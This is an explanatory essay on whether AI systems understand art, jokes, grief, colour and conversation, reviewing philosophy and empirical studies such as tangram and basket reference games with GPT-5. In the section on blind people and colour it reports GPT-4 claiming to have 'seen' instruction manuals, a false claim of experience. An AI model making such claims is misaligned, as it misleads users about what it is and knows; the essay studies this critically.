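Arita and colleagues also tested whether 41 models could follow what people in the art world think about each other. In one puzzle, an artist paints a picture to unsettle people. One critic finds it merely pleasant and writes a rave review. A second critic, who was unsettled, criticises the review to the first critic, and a viewer who was also unsettled overhears them. The models had to say whether the viewer would expect the second critic to think the artist would feel positive or negative on hearing this conversation.

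The expected answer was "positive", because somebody had understood the painting, but only 13 of the 41 models gave it. Random guessing between the two options would have produced about 20 correct answers, so the models probably weren't just guessing. Many may have predicted that the first critic's review would upset the artist, which seems reasonable. The researchers say that the puzzle has no absolutely correct answer.

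### Pictures and jokes

A system can write a convincing critique without being able to tell which of two designs is better. In *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Have Good Taste?*, Yao and Qiu tested five models that can process images on 50 pairs of abstract pictures from a psychological test. The test's designers had deliberately spoiled one picture in each pair. The models chose the unspoiled one 49.5% of the time, which is no better than chance. In 1979, adults averaged about 70% and children about 60%.

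There is little criticism of such pictures for a model to repeat, so the test is good at showing whether a model can judge the pictures themselves. But the models were tiny by current standards, so the result is almost no evidence about leading ones. One model's score also ranged from 39% to 66% with small changes in the instructions. Answers were counted as correct if they matched the designers' view of which picture was better, but a person who preferred the spoiled one would not have misunderstood anything.

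Paintings that depict a subject give models more to interpret. *Artwork Interpretation with Vision Language Models* (2025) examined how three models interpreted the emotions in 38 artworks. The models often recognised the emotion and how the artist had expressed it, but tended to fail when an artist used a conventional sign in a new or ambivalent way. This failure resembles the one over Hamlet, since in both cases the usual meaning was available and the work departed from it.

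Jokes are convenient for testing understanding because people often agree about what the joke is, even when they disagree about whether it is funny. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (Vural, Kukul and colleagues, 2026) used cartoons from *The New Yorker*'s caption contest. One shows a giant amoeba taking up space on a plane, and the correct caption is "I don't care if he's single-celled, he should have bought two seats." To match the caption to the cartoon, a model has to recognize that someone is making an ordinary complaint about a passenger, but that the passenger is an amoeba.

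The researchers compared models with a professional captionist and 21 other people. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, did best at the matching task:

| Task | Expert | Other people | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the cartoon's caption among five | 100% | 53% | 83% |
| Choosing the preferred caption of two, in a set built from the contest's finalists | 100% | 66% | 63% |
| Telling one of the public's top ten captions from one ranked about 1,000th | 60% | 55% | 69% |
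| Telling a caption ranked in the 30s from one ranked in the 300s | 40% | 52% | 55% |

The expert had a perfect score on the first two tasks but did worse than chance on the last, though they probably still understood the jokes. Vural and colleagues suggest that experts value originality and craft, while the public prefers more accessible captions. So in the last two rows, a model's score measures how well it predicts popular taste, and a low score doesn't necessarily mean that it failed to understand a caption.

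Some of o3's success might come from exposure to the magazine. OpenAI has an agreement with the magazine's publisher to display content in OpenAI's products, though Vural and colleagues note that this doesn't show that o3 trained on the captions. The expert had years of experience with the contest and may also have remembered some of the finalists.

### Hints meant for one person

In all these tests, the models interpret something a person has made or chosen. But people who understand each other can also drop hints that nobody else in the room will get. To do this, they have to predict what one listener will notice and the others will miss.

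*Beneath the Surface* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026) tested this ability with a game based on the board game *Dixit*. Four models each hold picture cards. One model, the storyteller, secretly picks a card and gives a clue to it. The others each add a card that might fit the clue, then try to guess which card was the storyteller's. The storyteller scores only if some but not all of them guess correctly, so the clue can't be too obvious or too obscure.

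The models' clues were usually too obvious. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the storyteller, all the other players found its card 59% of the time. GPT-5 gave the clue "Too many heads of department" for a picture of a many-headed dragon, which is quite a good joke but does little to hide which card it describes.

The researchers then gave two copies of the same model a set of stories that their opponents hadn't seen, and told each copy that the other had them. The more advanced models gave 30% to 50% fewer obvious clues. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, hinted at a picture of a turkey by alluding to a Thanksgiving dinner in one of the stories. In a further experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 shared the stories but weren't told so, and their written reasoning showed little sign that they worked it out.

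Ahuja and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise allegories, using short stories that an AI system had written to allude to 27 historical events without naming them. Models had no published criticism of these stories to draw on, though they still needed to know the history. When the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to read as a literary critic, it identified the intended event 26% of the time. When they told it to read as a historian with a name that suited the event's culture, it did so 73% of the time.

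This large difference affects how we should interpret the other experiments. A model that leaves something out of an interpretation may have been able to find it, but didn't look for it or didn't think it was worth mentioning. If Ruth's chatbot never mentions that "understood" can be a grammatical term, she could ask whether the word has any technical senses before concluding that the chatbot can't find this one. But the more she hints, the less credit the chatbot deserves for finding it.

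These experiments included no people, so they don't show whether people would have given subtler clues or recognised more of the allegories. A clue that is obvious to three other models might be less obvious to three people, because models seem to notice much the same things.

### When readers disagree

*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared the sentences that models and readers picked out of the same texts. Pairs of readers agreed only slightly. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, which come from rival companies, agreed about five times as much. Newer models agreed with readers more than older ones did, but no model agreed with readers detectably more than another reader would.

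That is a respectable result for the models, since we can't reasonably expect a model to match a reader better than other readers do. But it also means that Ruth shouldn't put too much weight on a second chatbot giving the same interpretation of Herbert as the first. If two friends independently noticed the same thing in the poem, she would have better evidence that it was there.

Predicting which sentences readers will highlight is a much simpler task than interpreting a poem, but it is still not easy for newer models. *More Reader Data or a Better Teacher?* (2026) tested seven models released by October 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on this task. None of them beat the best earlier model by the margin the researchers had set in advance. Combining all seven models' rankings with each sentence's position on the page did better. But this predicts what a crowd of readers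 will highlight, and an individual reader might highlight something else.

If readers disagree because a text is ambiguous, an examiner can require answers to include the competing readings. In one of Foster and colleagues' questions, someone says they have a ton of backstory to explain, and a friend replies, "Drop the lore man." The friend could be asking to be spared the backstory, as DeepSeek R1 answered, or to hear it, as Gemini 3.1 Pro answered. Full marks required both readings. By this standard, Ruth and her chatbot would each have got half marks for their first readings of Herbert's last words.

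This works only if the examiner has thought of all the good readings. *From annotation to reasoning* (2026) recommends that researchers develop open-ended assignments with literary scholars and check unexpected interpretations against the text. A model could then get credit for seeing something the scholars had missed, as it did with the writer who was surprised by a summary. An interpretation that merely sounded like criticism would also be less likely to succeed. But the scholars would have to judge whether the text supported the new interpretation, and they might disagree about that too.

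Another test is whether a model's interpretation helps people read. In *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?*, Zhi, Long and colleagues (2026) had 400 people analyse three published poems, including Langston Hughes's "Theme for English B". Some saw one AI interpretation of each poem, some could see three, and the rest saw none. The researchers graded how well people identified features of the poem's style and explained their effects, and asked them how much they had enjoyed it.

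People who saw one interpretation and people who could see three both wrote better analyses than people who saw none, but only those who saw one enjoyed the poems more. Only people who had not studied the humanities at college got this extra enjoyment. In both groups, those who relied heavily on the AI did better at the task but enjoyed the poems less.

In Isenberg's terms, the AI gave good directions. They may have come largely from published criticism of the poems, and a reader who found them useful could not have known whether they did.

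## Can one understand an experience one has never had?

Suppose Ruth tells the chatbot why the end of "Prayer (I)" matters to her. Her brother died in the spring, and she has read the poem most nights since, though she isn't sure that anyone hears her. The chatbot replies that she may be missing the one person she never had to explain herself to. This is true, and Ruth had never put it that way. But the chatbot learned about grief from other people's writing, and Ruth can't share her grief with it in full, as she could Herbert's poem by pasting in the text.

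### A bat and a colour scientist

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), the philosopher Thomas Nagel gave a reason to doubt that any amount of description could let someone understand an experience they have never had. On his definition, a creature has conscious experience if there is something it is like to be that creature. There is presumably something it is like to be a bat, which finds its way by shrieking and detecting the echoes. If Ruth imagines hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in her mouth, she learns at most what it would be like for *her* to behave like a bat. Nagel thinks a complete account of the bat's brain wouldn't help either, because an account that any scientist could follow leaves out the bat's point of view.

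In Nagel's view, Ruth can know what a friend's toothache is like because the two of them are similar enough for her to take up the friend's point of view, so he isn't claiming that experiences are private. This kind of understanding comes in degrees because similarity does. Some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking with their mouths or tapping a cane, and Nagel suggests that someone who knew what this was like might imagine roughly what a bat's sonar is like.

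How well a chatbot could understand Ruth's grief would then depend on whether it has any experiences and how much they resemble hers. But grief is more than a feeling. Ruth still picks up her phone to send her brother a joke, she dreads his birthday, and she is angry with a doctor who did nothing wrong. Someone could understand how these things are connected without knowing exactly how any of them feels. Nagel's argument doesn't rule this out, since he allows that a Martian who couldn't see might understand lightning as a physical event.

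The philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, from 1982, separates the feeling from the facts more sharply. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision from books and a black-and-white television. One day she walks out and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson argued roughly as follows:

1. Mary already knew all the physical facts about seeing red.
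2. When she sees the tomato, she learns what it is like to see red.
3. So some facts about seeing red are not physical facts.

Many philosophers accept that something important happens to Mary but deny that she learns a new fact. David Lewis thought that she gains the abilities to remember, imagine and recognise the experience of seeing red. Lectures can't give her this know-how, just as they can't teach anyone to ride a bicycle.

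Earl Conee objected that someone can have either the abilities or the knowledge without the other. Suppose Martha has seen burgundy and fire-engine red, but never the shade halfway between them. She is good at picturing intermediate shades, so she can imagine this one, but she doesn't know what it is like until she does. Someone staring at a tomato knows what red is like at that moment, even if they are very bad at imagining colours afterwards. Conee concluded that Mary gains acquaintance with red, meaning first-hand experience of it, which is neither a fact nor a skill.

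These philosophers would disagree about what a system lacks if it has only read about grief. On Jackson's original view, which he later abandoned, the system would be ignorant of a fact that more reading couldn't teach it. On Conee's view, it might know every fact about grief and be able to describe it completely, but still lack Ruth's acquaintance with it.

Lewis's view is more open to machines having the abilities, because he thought they could in principle come from something other than the experience, such as brain surgery. A program that sorts photographs by colour can recognise red things, but one of the abilities Lewis meant is recognising the *experience* of red, which a system can do only if it has experiences.

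All of them can accept that Mary understood a great deal before she left the room. She could explain why red looks more like orange than like green, and predict which colours someone with a defective retina would confuse. If understanding something means grasping how its parts are related, Mary had understood colour vision for years.

Mary is imaginary, though, and she knows everything about colour only because Jackson stipulates it. She also starts closer to colour vision than people who have been blind from birth. *Temperature, Color and the Brain* points out that in a well-lit room she sees black, white and grey with her cones, the same cells that provide colour vision.

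### What people born blind know about colour

*Aligning sensations* quotes John Locke's 1690 story of a studious blind man who boasted that he finally understood what scarlet was, and said it was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke told the story to show that nobody can get the idea of a colour from words. Nagel also thought such comparisons were of little use, but he suspected that a better method could convey much of the structure of seeing to someone born blind.

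*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) tested how much blind people learn about animals' appearance without any special method. Twenty people blind from birth and 20 sighted people sorted cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers measured how closely the two groups' piles matched and how consistently sighted people used the same words to describe their piles.

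| Feature | Match between blind and sighted groups (correlation) | Consistency of sighted people's descriptions (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind and sighted people agreed least about animals' colour, although colour is the easiest of the three to put into words. If blind people learned what animals look like by remembering what sighted people say, the groups should have agreed most about it. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Anyone who knows that a swan is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers, but not that it is white.

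The blind participants' mistakes fit this explanation. Half of them said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When the researchers asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe differed most in shape from the other two, 63% of the blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird, while 65% of the sighted participants chose the parrot. Inference sometimes led to more accurate answers than sight did. Sharks have scales that are too fine to see easily, and 55% of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, while 75% of the sighted participants said that they have skin.

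Kim and colleagues can't entirely rule out an explanation closer to Locke's. Blind people have felt round things, so they can connect the word "round" with their own experience, but they can connect "white" only with other words.

In 2021 Kim, Bedny and two other researchers asked 20 blind and 19 sighted people about the colours of 54 objects, and also about why things have the colours they do (Barratt, *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, 2021). Only half of the blind participants said that bananas were yellow, compared with nearly all of the sighted ones, but the groups had similar ideas about the reasons for colours. Both expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, but not two books. They made the same kind of prediction about objects from an imaginary island, such as a gem that the islanders used for power, which nobody could have heard about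 before. For objects like stop signs, about half of each group explained the colour by convention, and about a quarter said that it made the object easier to see. Even a blind person who thought that polar bears were black gave the sensible reason that black would absorb heat (Indiana Public Media, *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color*, 2022).

The blind people in these studies did not know colour facts reliably but handled new cases well, which is much better evidence of understanding than knowing the facts. Locke had expected the opposite, that a blind person might learn that marigolds are yellow but would have no idea what it meant. Bedny told the National Eye Institute, in *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), that talking to people conveys deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary colour facts.

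Blind people's understanding of colour may still work differently from sighted people's. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes an experiment in which people compared colour words in a brain scanner. The similarity of the colours was reflected in the activity of visual cortex in sighted people, and of regions associated with language in blind people. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found no especially large differences between blind and sighted people for other "visual" words, such as "sparkle". Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people who had been blind from early in life judged red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though less strongly.

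The studies show that people can do without one kind of experience when they have plenty of others, so a system with no senses at all might not be able to understand colour as well as blind people do. Blind people feel the heat of the sun, choose clothes that others will see, and know what it is to want someone's attention. All of this could help them work out why a stop sign is red.

### What models learn without a body

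A language model trained only on text is a more extreme case. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind people, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 to guess how many colours various objects have. For instance, a fairy-tale book probably has more colours than an instruction manual, because its makers want to appeal to children. Both groups of people and GPT-4 gave more colours to objects like the fairy-tale book. On average, a blind person's guesses correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, and another sighted person's at 0.72. GPT-4's guesses correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people.

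Their explanations differed more. A blind participant reasoned that an instruction manual would need to be one colour so that people could find it among other booklets. A sighted participant relied on having seen manuals. GPT-4 wrote, "Most I've seen usually have a base color", though it had never seen one. It had apparently learned both sighted people's answers and how they justify them.

GPT-4 is also good at arbitrary colour facts that many blind people get wrong, such as that aardvarks are brown and axolotls are pink. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether it has anything like the blind participants' theory of why objects are colourful, or relies on an enormous memory of what people have written. This is again the difference between EQUATION and LOOK-UP, and the correlations can't show which one describes GPT-4.

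Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with people on about 4,400 words. People had rated the words on many scales, such as how good or bad the thing is, and how much one experiences it by smelling it or by moving one's legs. The models, which PolyU (2025), the Hong Kong university that led the study, lists as GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, rated the same words. As the title says, they reproduced the non-sensory side of human concepts much better than the sensory and motor side. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), gives correlations with people's average ratings for the two OpenAI models:

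| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory scales (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Sensory and motor scales (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| How much one experiences the thing by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| How easy the thing is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| How much one experiences it with the feet and legs | 0.38 | 0.58 |

OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on text alone and GPT-4 on both text and images. GPT-4 improved most on the scales most closely related to sight, and improved on touch too, which suggests that the images helped. But the two models also differed in ways OpenAI had not disclosed, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from images. On sight, touch and taste, a single run of GPT-4 agreed with individual people about as well as those people agreed with each other.

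In DW's *AI art can't match human creativity, yet* (2025), Xu says that a model that can't smell a rose or touch a daisy can't truly represent a flower "in all its richness". This may be true, but the ratings are weak evidence for it, because a system that can't smell could still learn how much people experience flowers through smell. A low score shows that a model has learned less than it could about human senses. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) studies models trained directly on people's sensory ratings. If such training brought a model's ratings into line with ours, that wouldn't show that the model had begun to smell.

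*The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports that models also anchor the meaning of abstract concepts differently from people, although a model might be expected to do better with grief, which nobody can smell or touch, than with flowers. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that models fail to understand. Blind people seem to form their ideas about colour differently from sighted people, but they still understand a good deal about it.

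### Seeing it from where she stands

Ruth mainly wants the chatbot to understand her own grief, rather than grief in general. The philosopher Stephen Grimm has argued that understanding a person differs from understanding a falling object, because we have to see why an action seemed worth doing from that person's point of view. Suppose Ruth keeps her brother's voicemails but never plays them. Someone who knew that many bereaved people do this could have predicted it without seeing the point, but if they took up her view, they would see that deleting the voicemails would be another loss.

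Olivia Bailey describes something similar for emotions. She calls it "humane understanding", which means directly grasping that another person's emotion makes sense. She thinks this takes empathy, which involves imagining their situation and feeling something of the emotion ourselves. Ruth's anger at the doctor is unfair, but a friend who imagines that week in the hospital can see how the doctor came to look like an enemy.

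The common claim that nobody can understand a loss like Ruth's without having had one is only partly true. Imagination has to start from something, but the friend who has never lost a brother may have lost a grandmother, been homesick, or waited all night for a phone call. Adam Smith observed in 1759 that a man can sympathise with a woman in childbirth, although he can't imagine himself suffering her pains. Having had a similar loss can also hinder understanding. Ruth's aunt, whose own brother died after a long illness, may assume that Ruth must be partly relieved, because she herself was.

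Psychologists can test such claims by measuring empathic accuracy, which is how well one person guesses what another is thinking and feeling. William Ickes and colleagues developed the standard method around 1990. They film two people talking. Each of them then watches the film, stops it wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. The partner watches the film with the same pauses and guesses. Judges give a guess 2 points if it is essentially the same as what the person wrote, 1 if it is similar, and 0 if it is different. With *n* pauses, the score is:

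accuracy = total points ÷ 2*n*

Twelve points over twenty pauses would therefore be 30%. Strangers typically score about 20%, and close friends about 30%. So even people who understand each other well by ordinary standards miss most of what the other is thinking at a given moment, and it is unreasonable to expect a machine to miss nothing.

Sara Hodges and colleagues used this method in 2010 to test whether similar experience helps. New mothers, pregnant women and women who had never been pregnant watched films of other new mothers talking. The new mothers guessed the filmed women's thoughts about as accurately as the other viewers did, but showed more concern for them. The result may not apply to grief, and women without children have usually heard a lot about babies. Still, it counts against the idea that we can understand only what we have been through, at least if guessing thoughts is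 a fair measure of understanding.

Researchers can give a model the same kind of test. In a 2024 study by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak, people described a difficult situation they were in and rated how strongly they felt emotions such as sadness and fear. Microsoft's Bing Chat estimated these ratings from the descriptions, and was more accurate overall than other people who read them. But estimating a few emotions is easier than guessing a thought. Most people in a given situation feel much the same, so a system could do well by predicting only what people typically feel, without understanding anyone in particular. Such a system would do badly with someone like Ruth's aunt if she described her brother's death without mentioning her relief.

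### If the chatbot feels nothing, or nobody knows

Some people would say that AI systems can't understand anything if they have no experiences at all. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that understanding requires awareness. *Understanding without Consciousness* (Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi) argues against this view by distinguishing the structure of a meaning from the conscious experience of it. Its example is the mathematical concept of a group, which came from the conscious work of mathematicians such as Évariste Galois. Once Galois had defined the concept, groups had properties that did not depend on anyone being aware of them. The paper therefore argues that a system without awareness could work with the concept and understand it.

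This is more convincing for groups than for grief, because grief is partly a matter of how things feel. A system without experiences could grasp that Ruth's anger comes from having been helpless, and that an apology from the doctor wouldn't ease it. But it would lack whatever Mary lacked before she saw the tomato, and unlike Mary, who had at least seen black and white, it would have no experience to start from.

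The loss might extend beyond feelings. Chen and colleagues mention the view that some understanding depends on consciously imagining things. We can know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth, but we understand this better, or perhaps differently, when someone puts a peppercorn next to a bowling ball. If Bailey is right that humane understanding requires feeling, a system that felt nothing could not have it. Its understanding of Ruth's grief might still be compatible with hers in many ways, and it might have a good idea of how she saw it. But if it claimed to know how she felt in the way another bereaved person might, the claim would be as false as GPT-4's remark about the manuals it had seen.

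Nobody knows whether AI systems have experiences. Ruth can't find out by asking, because the chatbot learned to write about feelings from people who had them, and would probably do it well whether or not it had any itself. She also can't conclude that it feels nothing just because she can't imagine being a chatbot. Nagel points out that intelligent Martians would be wrong to reason this way about us.

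Even if she learned that the chatbot was conscious, she would not know that it understood her grief from its own experience. Its experiences might be as different from hers as a bat's experience of sonar, which she cannot imagine. It may never have had a particular person to lose, or expected to share a future with them.

Ruth can still test how well the chatbot understands the parts of her grief she can describe. Her brother's football team, which never wins anything, is in a cup final on Saturday. She could ask the chatbot how she will feel if they win, then see whether its answer fits her in particular or would fit anyone whose brother had died.

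## Do people and AI systems build common ground when they talk?

Suppose the chatbot answers that if the team wins, Ruth will reach for her phone to tell her brother before she remembers that she can't. "The phone thing again," she types. Now either of them can write "the phone thing" to refer to all of it, including the jokes she nearly sends him. Friends build up many expressions like this, which mean little to anyone else and are among the clearest signs of common ground, or what partners take each other to share. The chatbot can use Ruth's expression too, but that doesn't settle whether they have common ground.

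Psychologists who study how people come to share expressions usually have them talk about things that are much easier to check than grief. In a referential communication task, one partner describes objects so that the other can pick them out, and the researchers count how often the other picks correctly. Several teams have recently given AI systems the same kind of task, with abstract shapes, baskets and puzzle pieces.

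### How two people settle on a name

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, had pairs of students sit on either side of a screen with identical sets of 12 tangrams, figures made by rearranging the same seven shapes. One student, the describer, had the figures in a particular order. The other, the matcher, had to put her own set in that order by talking with the describer. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time. Over the first four rounds, one describer referred to one of the figures as:

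1. "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front"
2. "the person ice skating that has two arms?"
3. "the person ice skating, with two arms"
4. "the ice skater"

The describer still called the figure "the ice skater" in the last two rounds. Describers used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and the pairs misplaced only 2% of the figures.

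Practice at describing can't alone explain this, because in the 1960s Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer found that describers shortened their descriptions only if the listener could speak in return. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs therefore treat referring as something two people do together. The describer *presents* a description. The matcher *accepts* it by saying something like "okay" or by letting the describer go on to the next figure. If the matcher can't accept it, the partners *repair*, expand or replace it until they have a version that satisfies both. For instance, when one describer called a figure the rabbit, the matcher said only "Uh", and the describer added that it was asleep, with its ears and head pointing down. In *Grounding in communication* (1991), Clark and Brennan call this process grounding and argue that partners can't properly update their common ground without it.

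Partners also try to keep their joint effort low. Ruth could spend ten minutes composing a description that nobody could misunderstand, but trying a rough one and seeing whether her friend follows is usually less work for both of them. Partners move on when they have enough evidence of understanding for their purpose, and a surgeon asking for a clamp needs more evidence than someone gossiping at a bus stop. The evidence can mislead them, because a matcher who has misunderstood may go on to the next figure without noticing, as Clark's son might have done with the shell on the beach.

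In 1996, Brennan and Clark proposed that a name like "the ice skater" reflects a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between particular partners to see and name a thing in a certain way. Another pair might call the same figure "the sleepwalker". If the describer switched to "the sleepwalker" after four rounds of "the ice skater", the matcher might start looking for a different figure. A newcomer who said "the sleepwalker" would not be breaking an agreement. *When conceptual pacts are broken* reports partner-specific effects on how listeners understand such names, meaning that the effects depend on the pair's history. According to Ibarra and Tanenhaus (2016), one of the main questions in research on pacts has been how far they are partner-specific.

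People understand a conversation better when they take part in it than when they only hear it. In a 1989 study by Michael Schober and Herbert Clark, people who overheard the conversation did worse at picking out the figures than the matcher did, because they couldn't ask about anything they hadn't followed. A language model learned language largely from other people's exchanges, so it is something like a very experienced overhearer. A referential communication task tests how well the model does as a conversational partner.

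### Twelve baskets

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) used pictures of 12 baskets that had no obvious names. (An LVLM is a language model that can take in images.) Eighty-nine pairs typed messages to each other over four rounds, with the same partner describing the baskets in every round. Some pairs were two people, some were two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the rest were a person and GPT-5.2. The researchers switched off the model's reasoning so it would reply quickly.

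The human pairs placed 80% of the baskets correctly in the first round and over 90% in the last, and they needed fewer words each round. One pair ended up calling a basket the "scary rodent", a name the matcher had helped find. Another person referred to "the one we worked hard on last time", a description only their partner could have used.

When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy began at 85% and then fell by about 15 percentage points a round. When a person described the baskets to GPT-5.2, accuracy started lower than in any other group and didn't improve, although these pairs typed the most. Two copies of GPT-5.2 began at 92% accuracy and fell to 77%. They used about three times as many words as two people did in the first round, and they didn't use fewer in later rounds.

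In one of the mixed pairs, the AI matcher, GPT-5.2, kept asking whether a rabbit-shaped basket had little feet. By the fourth round, the person was calling it "the front facing rabbit with feet". GPT-5.2 confirmed that it had placed the front-facing rabbit with red eyes and little feet, mentioning the red eyes even though the person had just left them out. The person had adapted to the model's way of describing the basket, but the model hadn't adapted to the person's.

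Some of the failures had less to do with grounding. In later rounds, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order or described the wrong basket. One matcher spent two rounds working out which of two very similar baskets the model meant. When that basket came up again in the third round, GPT-5.2 described one shaped like a cat's head. Someone who loses their place in a list may still understand their partner well. Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 "showed no hint of any ability to build common ground", but the accuracy figures can't support a claim that strong, because describing the wrong basket lowers a pair's accuracy whatever the partners have agreed to call things.

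The researchers also ran small follow-ups with pairs of AI systems, with at most two runs per setting. With reasoning switched on, two copies of GPT-5.2 placed between 92% and 100% of the baskets correctly in the last round. Zeng and colleagues don't count this as evidence of common ground, because accuracy didn't rise steadily from round to round. But one misplaced basket lowers a pair's accuracy by 8 percentage points, and a pair that starts with 11 or 12 baskets right has almost no room to improve. These runs suggest that much of the original decline came from switching reasoning off. The descriptions stayed long, though, so the models still weren't communicating more efficiently.

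Pairs of different models did worse than two copies of the same model. GPT-5.2 paired with Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished at 50%, whichever model was describing. GPT-5.2 paired with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 finished at 8% in one arrangement of roles and 63% in the other.

### Learning what works

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) got a very different result for pairs of AI systems in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*. Their pairs took 50 turns with 10 tangrams, so each figure came up five times. On each turn, one partner described a figure and the other picked one, without discussion. They then saw whether the choice was right and swapped roles. The AI model was GPT-5, with a low level of reasoning.

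| Partners | Baskets, from first round to last | Tangrams, from first ten turns to last ten |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 80% to over 90% | 81% to 93% |
| Two copies of the model | 92% to 77% | 56% to 99% |
| A person and the model | Fell steeply from 85% if the model described; low and flat if the person did | 54% to about 70% |

Several differences in design could explain why the AI pairs declined with baskets and improved with tangrams. In the tangram game, the screen marked the figure to describe, so GPT-5 couldn't lose its place in a list. Both partners also learned after every turn whether a description had worked, while the pairs with baskets got feedback only between rounds. A model has the exact wording of earlier turns in its context window, so once it knows which descriptions worked, it can repeat them. Swapping roles may have helped too, by showing each partner how the other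 described things. Neither study varied these features one at a time, so we can't say which mattered most, though the follow-ups with baskets suggest that reasoning mattered.

People repeat descriptions that worked, but they also shorten them. The human pairs cut their descriptions from 20 words to 6. The AI pairs became almost perfectly accurate, but their descriptions only went from 58 words to 56. Most of the people's descriptions compared the figure to something, such as an ice skater. Only 5% of the AI pairs' descriptions relied on a comparison alone, and most of the rest described the figure's geometry or combined geometry with a comparison.

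When people were paired with GPT-5, they often proposed a short name that it didn't take up. Describers generally changed their wording for a figure less if it had worked the previous time than if it had failed. GPT-5 did this with another copy of itself, but not detectably with a person.

In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues tried to fix these problems with a "humanlike" prompt, instructing GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them as the game went on. The mixed pairs' messages were now about as short as those of human pairs, GPT-5 kept to descriptions that had worked, and 59% of its partners thought it was human, up from 12% with the original prompt. But accuracy improved only slightly and remained well below that of human pairs. The partners in mixed pairs also reused less of each other's wording than those in human pairs did.

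Two copies of GPT-5 with the same prompt became brief and highly accurate. So GPT-5 could settle on short names, and its wordiness wasn't the only thing limiting the mixed pairs. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners also need to already see the figures in similar ways. If GPT-5 writes "leaping dancer", another copy may see the dancer in the same figure, while a person may see it in a different one. The difficulties that different models had with the baskets fit this suggestion, but they are weak evidence for it because Zeng and colleagues didn't test two copies of Claude or two of Gemini, and these models may simply have been worse at the task.

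The reading experiments, where models agreed with each other far more than readers did, showed a similar pattern. If a person and a model see things differently, the person will have to do more grounding with the model than with another person to reach the same level of understanding. Mixed pairs can still succeed. Jones and colleagues report that models settled on shared names with human listeners after Saujas Vaduguru and colleagues trained the models to communicate successfully and briefly.

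### Agreements with one partner in particular

When two partners use the same words, they may have agreed on them, or they may both be using words that anyone would choose. If Ruth and the chatbot both write "the phone thing", the expression came from their conversation, but each of them could have picked up "grief comes in waves" elsewhere.

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, found a way to separate the two. They started with recordings of 42 human pairs playing a tangram game, and had 45 pairs of GPT-5 play a version of it with a high level of reasoning. They then made artificial pairs. To do this, they took a round from one real pair and matched it with a round from another, in which the players had discussed the same figure at about the same stage of the game. Both players in an artificial pair had experience of describing the figure, but not with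 each other. The researchers measured how many turns contained an expression that both partners used:

shared ratio = turns with at least one shared expression ÷ all turns

If partners share expressions because of their history together, the ratio should drop in the artificial pairs. It did for people. About one turn in five contained a shared expression in the real pairs, but the 21 artificial pairs had only 14 shared expressions in total. For GPT-5, the ratio was 97.9% in the real pairs and 98.2% in the artificial ones, so by this measure its shared expressions did not depend on the partners' history together.

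GPT-5 succeeded in 95% of rounds, but it showed no sign of needing less effort as the game went on. Late in the game, people used about 30% as many content words as at the start, while GPT-5 used about 90% as many. People came up with names like "the batman", while GPT-5 gave descriptions such as a lime-green crown with three prongs, sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch.

The result leaves open whether GPT-5 can form a conceptual pact. Its turns were about eight times as long as people's, so almost any two of them would have shared some expression. With the ratio already near 100%, a shared history had no room to raise it. GPT-5 also had fewer chances to form pacts, because the researchers ended a game as soon as a describer gave away the figure's label. A figure came up less than twice in an average AI game and about four times in a human one. The matching was also a little stricter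 for GPT-5. Its artificial pairs had described exactly the same piece, while people's might have described pieces with the same outline but different colours or sizes, so they would share fewer words.

When the researchers counted how much material the pairs shared, rather than whether they shared any, the real AI pairs shared slightly more than the artificial ones in the middle of the game. Comparing real and artificial pairs would be more revealing with the brief version of GPT-5 that Jones and colleagues produced, because its names were short enough for a difference to show.

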